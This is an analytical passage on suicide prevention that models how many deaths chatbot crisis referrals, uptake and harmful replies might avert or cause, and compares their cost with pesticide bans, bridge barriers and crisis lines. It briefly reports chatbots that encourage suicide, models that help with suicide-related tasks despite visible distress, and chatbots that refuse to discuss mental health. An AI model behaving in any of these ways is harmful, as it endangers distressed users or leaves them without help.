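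Studies of very different services also found that many people who are offered help drop out before they receive it. Fewer than one in ten people who scored in the severe range on the Dutch crisis line's website went on to its contact page. Fewer than half of the American callers who were referred went on to use mental health care.

The evidence conflicts most on whether people's own accounts match what happens to them later. Most people who received follow-up calls from one crisis centre said the calls had kept them alive. Very few veterans asked the Veterans Crisis Line to stop sending them letters, but those who received the letters attempted suicide as often as other callers. Both findings may be right, because the calls and the letters were different programmes. Feeling helped matters for its own sake, but where people's accounts and records of attempts disagree, the records are the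 better guide to deaths.

Tests of chatbots seem to disagree about referral too. In DistressBench, models offered some route to human help in about 98% of the crises they recognised, while ChatGPT's version for teenagers missed more than a quarter of the referrals that psychiatrists thought necessary. Part of the gap arises because the DistressBench figure leaves out every crisis the models failed to recognise, so many of the missing referrals probably happened because the model didn't recognise the crisis.

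Two newer reviews of restricting access to means are relevant here: one is more reassuring about barriers than earlier analyses, and the other gives some reason for caution about the evidence on pesticide bans. *Cost-effectiveness of Installing Barriers at Bridge and Cliff Sites for Suicide Prevention* (Bandara, Pirkis and colleagues, 2022) pooled ten studies and found no change in suicides at nearby sites after barriers went up (rate ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.20), whereas the earlier analyses had put the rise at about 45%. All nine studies in *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* found fewer pesticide suicides after a ban, but only one had a low risk of bias in every respect, and the range of 7% to 45% for all suicides comes from only three of the studies.

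### Care as a series of filters

In *Mental Illness in the Community* (1980), the psychiatrist David Goldberg and the social work researcher Peter Huxley offered a way to put such different layers in one calculation. They described psychiatric care in Britain as a series of filters between the community and the hospital. They estimated that about 250 of every 1,000 people had a mental disorder in a given year, and that 230 of those saw a family doctor. The doctor recognised the disorder in about 140, 17 reached a psychiatrist, and 6 went into hospital.

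The model shows where effort is wasted. A better hospital does nothing for someone whose doctor never noticed the illness, and a filter that already lets nearly everyone through has little room for improvement. A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts also passes through filters. They have to confide, the chatbot has to recognise the danger and refer them, they have to act on the referral, and the help has to work. As a formula:

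deaths averted = deaths × share who confided in a chatbot × share correctly referred × uptake × reduction in risk among those helped

An example for the United States needs five inputs, and only the first is well measured:

- **49,000 deaths a year.** Toro Ruilowa and colleagues give slightly more than this for 2023, the highest number ever reported.
- **5% confided.** This is a guess. If a fifth of ChatGPT's users are American, about 270,000 Americans raise suicidal plans or intent with it each week, equal to 2% of the adults who have serious thoughts of suicide in a year. The share would be higher over several months. But young people use chatbots most, and Omary and Huddleston point out that they have the lowest suicide rate of any age group.
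- **75% correctly referred.** When models in the tests by Rein and colleagues recognised a crisis, about 65% of their final replies included everything clinicians wanted on sources of help, and about 98% of the conversations offered some route to it.
- **10% uptake.** This is lower than the cautious estimate of 16% for Koko's control group, whose members may have been more willing to seek help.
- **30% lower risk among those helped.** This is generous for a single call, though below the 43% for safety plans with follow-up.

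Of the 49,000 people who would otherwise die, 2,450 confide in a chatbot. About 1,838 of them get a proper referral, 184 use it, and the help prevents 55 deaths.

Raising the share referred from 75% to 95% would avert about 15 more deaths a year. Doubling uptake to 20% would avert about 55 more. A national measure that cut all suicides by 1% would avert about 490.

A 1% reduction in suicides is hard to achieve. Bandara and colleagues estimate that barriers at seven Australian bridges would prevent about 100 suicides over ten years, or about 0.3% of the total in a country where more than 3,000 people die by suicide each year. Pesticide bans have a much larger effect where pesticides are a common method. WHO's *New study highlights cost-effectiveness of bans on pesticides* (2020) reports a model in which bans reduce suicides across 14 countries by 6.5%. The United States has no such obvious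 target. If a campaign for a 1% measure had a one in ten chance of success, it would avert an expected 49 deaths a year, slightly fewer than doubling uptake would.

### Changing the assumptions

Nobody has measured the share who confided or the reduction in risk. The table shows how many more deaths doubling uptake would prevent each year under different guesses at both.

| Share who confided | Risk falls by 5% | Risk falls by 30% | Risk falls by 50% |
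|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 11 | 18 |
| 5% | 9 | 55 | 92 |
| 20% | 37 | 221 | 368 |

Every figure is below 490, so a successful 1% measure still has the advantage. If the reduction in risk is 30%, doubling uptake would match that measure only if about 44% of the people who die had first confided in a chatbot.

Doubling uptake still averts 3.75 times as many deaths as raising referral from 75% to 95%, whatever the values for confiding and risk, because those two values appear in both calculations and cancel out. The ratio does depend on the 75% starting point. Companion apps gave crisis referrals in only 5.4% of test conversations. Raising that to 82.9%, the rate for general-purpose chatbots, would multiply the benefit about fifteenfold, so for those apps referral should come first.

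The absolute numbers are unreliable, because any claim that better referrals would save hundreds of lives a year, or hardly any, relies on a guess about two unmeasured quantities.

The formula also treats everyone at each stage as equally likely to die and equally easy to help. People who call only after a lot of persuasion may benefit less than those who were ready to call, in which case doubling uptake would avert fewer than 55 deaths. But they may also be the people in most danger, so doubling uptake could instead avert more.

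### Harm needs its own term

The formula can never give a negative answer, which is its most serious defect. A harmful reply does its damage whether or not the chatbot also gives a phone number, so it needs a separate term:

deaths caused = deaths × share who confided × share who received a harmful reply × increase in risk from it

In the example, referral lowers the average risk of the 2,450 people who confided by 2.25%. If 5% of them received a harmful reply that raised their risk by 45%, the harm would cancel that benefit. Preventing those replies would then save as many lives as doubling uptake. The 5% and 45% are invented, but they illustrate how even rare harm can matter as much as the whole chain of referral.

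This second formula still leaves out people who were not in danger until a chatbot's replies made them worse. A reply can also make the other filters less effective, for example by persuading a teenager not to tell her parents.

Recent tests suggest that leading models are far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes more than 50,000 simulated conversations run by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. Most of the leading models still helped with suicide-related writing and other tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. A company that measured only explicit encouragement would miss that problem.

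The same reasoning applies to good replies. If the conversation itself lowered suicide risk by 3% for everyone who confided, it would avert about 74 deaths. That is more than the referral chain averts, because the conversation reaches all 2,450 people rather than only the 184 who seek help.

### What a prevented death costs

Published costs differ by a factor of thousands. Each figure per death below is simply the published cost divided by the estimated number of deaths averted.

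| Measure | Cost | Deaths averted | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for governments to ban pesticides sooner | $7 million | About 26,000 expected | About $280 |
| Pesticide bans in 14 countries | 0.7 international cents per person a year | 28,000 a year | Roughly 1,000 international dollars |
| 988 Lifeline, counting only ages 15 to 34 | $1.5 billion | 4,372 at most | At least $340,000 |
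| Barriers at seven Australian bridges | $114 million over ten years | 100 | About $1.1 million |

**Pesticide bans.** *The cost-effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides to prevent suicides* (Lee, Chisholm and colleagues, 2021) provides the costs and deaths in the second row, but not a cost per death. An international dollar buys in each country what a US dollar buys in America. If the 28,000 deaths are 6.5% of all suicides in those countries and their suicide rate is near the world average, the countries together have well over four billion people, and the bans cost a little over 30 million international dollars a year. The model leaves the effect on harvests uncertain, though WHO reports no discernible fall in crop yields after bans in Bangladesh, South Korea and Sri Lanka.

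The first row shows the cost of persuading and helping governments to act. In 2021 the charity evaluator GiveWell recommended a grant of about $7 million over three years to a University of Edinburgh group that helps regulators identify and ban the pesticides most often involved in suicides. GiveWell's *Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention* gives the group a 60% chance of affecting policy in Sri Lanka and Nepal, 50% in one Indian state and 30% in China. It assumes the group's work would bring any ban forward by nine years. These are guesses, and GiveWell warns readers not to take its cost estimates literally. The $280 is also the figure before adjusting for possible farm losses and enforcement costs.

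Bandara and colleagues calculate that bridge barriers return $2.40 for every dollar spent over ten years, if each life is valued at $3.1 million. When they counted only the years of life saved within the decade, the return fell to 50 cents. They estimated that barriers at 19 cliff sites would avert 53 deaths, but the uncertainty range ran from 30 extra deaths to 101 fewer. A study of an American bridge, described in *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide*, found a barrier highly cost-effective even on the assumption that everyone it stopped would make another attempt by a different method.

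**Crisis lines.** Vishal Patel, who led the 988 study, gave the $1.5 billion figure for cumulative federal investment in an interview with Shastri (2026), in *Young adult suicide rate down 11% over 2.5 years*. If the Lifeline prevented only about 2,600 of the 4,372 deaths, each cost nearly $580,000 to prevent, and if it prevented none, the cost per death prevented is meaningless. The calculation also leaves out deaths prevented in other age groups and the relief of millions of other callers.

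LifeLine International's *The Benefits of Investment in Crisis Support Services* (2026) cites a Belgian study with a much more favourable estimate, in which spending about €219,000 on phone and chat services saved the public health service €1.45 million. LifeLine International is a network of crisis lines and has an interest in the result. The saving also comes from a model in which the services prevent about 36% of suicides and attempts among the people who use them. That is even more generous than the 30% in the example, and no study of deaths has shown an effect that large.

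*The Value of Suicide Prevention*, a broader review by Le, Le and colleagues, summarises more than 60 economic evaluations, and its results are consistent with the table. Restricting pesticides cost $110 to $4,800 per year of life saved, while barriers mostly cost $6,500 to $103,000 per year of healthy life. Most of the evaluations took place in rich countries, although most suicides happen elsewhere.

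No AI company seems to have published the cost of its safeguards. The software may be cheap compared with the crisis services it refers people to, and a referral costs the company little mainly because somebody else pays for the call. By the earlier estimates, raising uptake among ChatGPT's American users from 10% to 20% would bring 988 about 117,000 more contacts a month, at a cost of nearly $90 million a year. If that averted 55 deaths a year, each death averted would cost about $1.6 million, more than with the Australian barriers. The true figure could be several times lower, because an extra call probably costs less than an average one and many contacts would come from the same people.

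### Five views of what should come first

People who hold these views mostly disagree about which measures should come first. Hawton and Pirkis, for example, want to keep clinical care as a mainstay, and hardly anyone who works on chatbots opposes restricting access to lethal means.

Pirkis, Hawton and their co-authors argue in *The Lancet Public Health* that **upstream measures should come first**, and GiveWell has recommended the pesticide work to donors. In the example, 46,550 of the 49,000 people who die never confided in a chatbot, so improving chatbots could not reach them. A pesticide ban doesn't depend on disclosure, an accurate detector or a phone call. The work is also neglected. When GiveWell made its recommendation, it knew of no other major donor, while several of the world's richest companies already had reasons to improve their chatbots. The case is much stronger for pesticides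 than for income support, whose effect on suicide nobody has measured well.

The case for putting replies first is that the reply is the only layer that reaches everyone who confides in a chatbot, including the nine in ten who, in the example, never use the referral. It is also the layer where a company could itself cause a death. Leibowicz and Saltz (2026) argue in *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health* that a chatbot that refuses to talk about mental health may abandon someone in a crisis. They accept that companies sometimes have to act before the evidence is conclusive, since people are already having these conversations. But no study has shown which replies reduce suicidal behaviour, so a company that puts replies first may spend years improving a score without reducing that behaviour.

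Referral should come first, because there is at least some evidence on suicide attempts for human help and none for chatbot conversations. The *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* from the Jed Foundation, an American nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults, calls for chatbots to connect young people directly to trained staff and to put connection to care ahead of time on the platform. It asks for one-tap contact with parents, counsellors and crisis lines, a safety plan during the conversation, and a check-in message one to three days later. The first two fit the evidence on uptake and planning fairly well. The check-in is less certain, because the largest study of caring letters found no effect on attempts. Referral also depends on available services, and LifeLine International counts 63 countries, with more than a billion people in total, that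 have no digital crisis service.

**Escalation first.** China's internet regulator came closest to this view in its 2025 draft rules, which would require contacting a user's guardian or emergency contact. The family of Mathias Habib demands something similar in its lawsuit. An alert passes the next step to someone who is well, rather than leaving it to the person least able to act, as a referral does. Sophie Rottenberg had a therapist, a close friend and loving parents, and none of them knew. Suppose an alert to a chosen contact lowers a person's risk by 10%. If 40% of those who confide have such a contact, alerts would avert about 98 deaths a year in the example, more than referral does. If only 5% have one, alerts would avert about 12. How many people sign up a contact therefore matters more than the detector's accuracy, and any loss of trust would reduce both estimates.

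Omary and Huddleston argue for fewer mandates. They warn that heavy penalties will lead to hotline-only replies, and that an abrupt referral, before the person feels any trust, can deepen shame and end the disclosure. Instead of a ban, they propose legal immunity like the protection websites have for what their users post, along with safe harbours for companies that invest in better detection. The safe harbour is the stronger half of the proposal because a company would have to make that investment to earn it. General immunity would remove one of the few outside pressures on a company whose chatbot does harm, at a time when most laws require procedures rather than results.

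### Why upstream dominance does not make replies unimportant

Even if access to means matters most, it does not follow that what chatbots say matters little, though some people make that inference. Omary and Huddleston come close to the same conclusion with a different argument, that isolation, family conflict and untreated illness work through mechanisms no technology policy will address. Leibowicz and Saltz accept that chatbots cannot solve economic inequality or poor access to care, but deny that this excuses developers, concluding, "We can, and must, do both." They are right, but the inference fails for three separate reasons, each of which has limits.

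First, an average effect is a poor guide to what the next dollar or hour will achieve. The seven Australian bridges had about 11 suicides a year between them, and each barrier costs about $16 million over ten years. At a site with one suicide every five years, an equally effective barrier would cost nearly $10 million per death averted, more than eight times as much as at those bridges. Similarly, pesticide bans may have little more to offer a country that has already banned its most dangerous pesticides.

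Improving chatbot replies also has diminishing returns. The leading models already avoid most harmful suggestions, so another year of work on that problem may achieve less than the last one did. The next improvement to a reply should therefore be compared with the next barrier or ban. Steeg and colleagues add that average effects can hide who benefits. They found only one study of bridge barriers that reported results by sex, and in that study suicides fell among men but not women.

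The second reason is comparative advantage. An engineer who trains language models can't build a barrier, and nobody outside the company can change how its chatbot replies. This is a much stronger reason to use engineers' time on chatbots than to spend money on them, because money and lobbying can support almost any kind of prevention. If a company spent $5 million on work that doubled uptake and averted 55 deaths, it would spend about $90,000 per death, not counting the cost of the extra calls. Even if GiveWell's estimate for pesticide work were a hundred times too optimistic, the same $5 million would avert about 180 deaths there.

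That calculation also might not apply to further funding. The 2021 grant was meant to cover all the Edinburgh group's costs for three years, so a second $7 million might have achieved much less than the first. Still, a company that wants its money to prevent as many suicides as possible has no good reason to spend all of it on its own product.

The third reason is that a duty not to cause harm doesn't depend on one's share of the total harm. A carmaker with faulty brakes can't excuse them by pointing out that speeding kills more people, or by paying for safer roads. Likewise, a company whose chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager has wronged that teenager even if its donations have saved a thousand people elsewhere. Someone who judges actions only by their total results would say a large enough donation makes up for the harm. But even on that view, the company should fix the replies and donate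 if it can afford both.

This duty requires reasonable care, such as testing for harmful replies, fixing the ones testers find and telling users the truth about alerts. It does not justify unlimited spending or require a company to turn its chatbot into a good counsellor. Once harmful replies are rare, further work on replies should be judged by how much good it does compared with crisis lines and pesticide bans.

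### Five kinds of effort and what each can reach

"Effort on AI safety" covers at least five different resources, and most cannot replace one another.

Engineers can improve a chatbot's replies, referrals and escalation. They can make a crisis line easier to contact, keep its link on screen, and help the chatbot recognize distress when a user asks for help with an ordinary task. If crisis lines agree, engineers could also build the warm handoff that companies still lack. Engineering can do little about access to means beyond having the chatbot give general advice to keep dangerous things at a distance, and it can't change social conditions.

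Evaluation has concentrated on replies because they are the easiest part to test. VERA-MH costs too little to run for expense to justify leaving it out. Studying referrals would now teach us more for the same effort, because uptake is unmeasured and a company could compare two versions of a referral within days. For escalation, the most useful figures would be the share of alerts that recipients considered justified and the share of users who stopped confiding after alerts began. Independent researchers need access to do any of this credibly, and Leibowicz and Saltz argue that a company's internal checks cannot replace independent ones.

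**Money** is the most flexible resource. It can pay for counsellors, follow-up calls and the text services where 988 has the least spare capacity. It can also support the upstream layers by funding technical help for regulators, as the pesticide grant did, or studies of whether income support prevents suicide. A company that sends more people to crisis lines has a particular reason to fund them, because without more funding those referrals could lengthen the wait for everyone else.

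**Data sharing** would connect layers of prevention that now exchange little information. The Jed Foundation wants companies to publish how often users reached 988 or completed a safety plan, which would be far more informative than a count of banners shown. It also proposes a shared system for spotting new high-risk prompts, similar to the databases that help platforms block known images of child abuse. Combined figures with no personal details could also help upstream prevention by alerting health officials to a sharp regional rise in questions about a particular danger, possibly months before any change appeared in death records. Such a rise could also come from a news story or a television drama, so officials would need other evidence before acting. Companies would have to keep the details from the public.

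**Policy** work can affect every layer of prevention, including the two that chatbots hardly affect. AI companies already lobby governments about rules for their own products. They could also support pesticide bans, barriers or stable funding for crisis lines, where their own interests would distort their advice less. Lawmakers could ask companies how many people use the services they are referred to, as well as how many referrals are made, and could give legal protection to companies that run properly supervised trials. Mische proposes reviewing the American suicide prevention strategy every year instead of about once a decade. Annual reviews would suit this subject because a single trial of referral or one good study of deaths among chatbot users could change the order of priorities.
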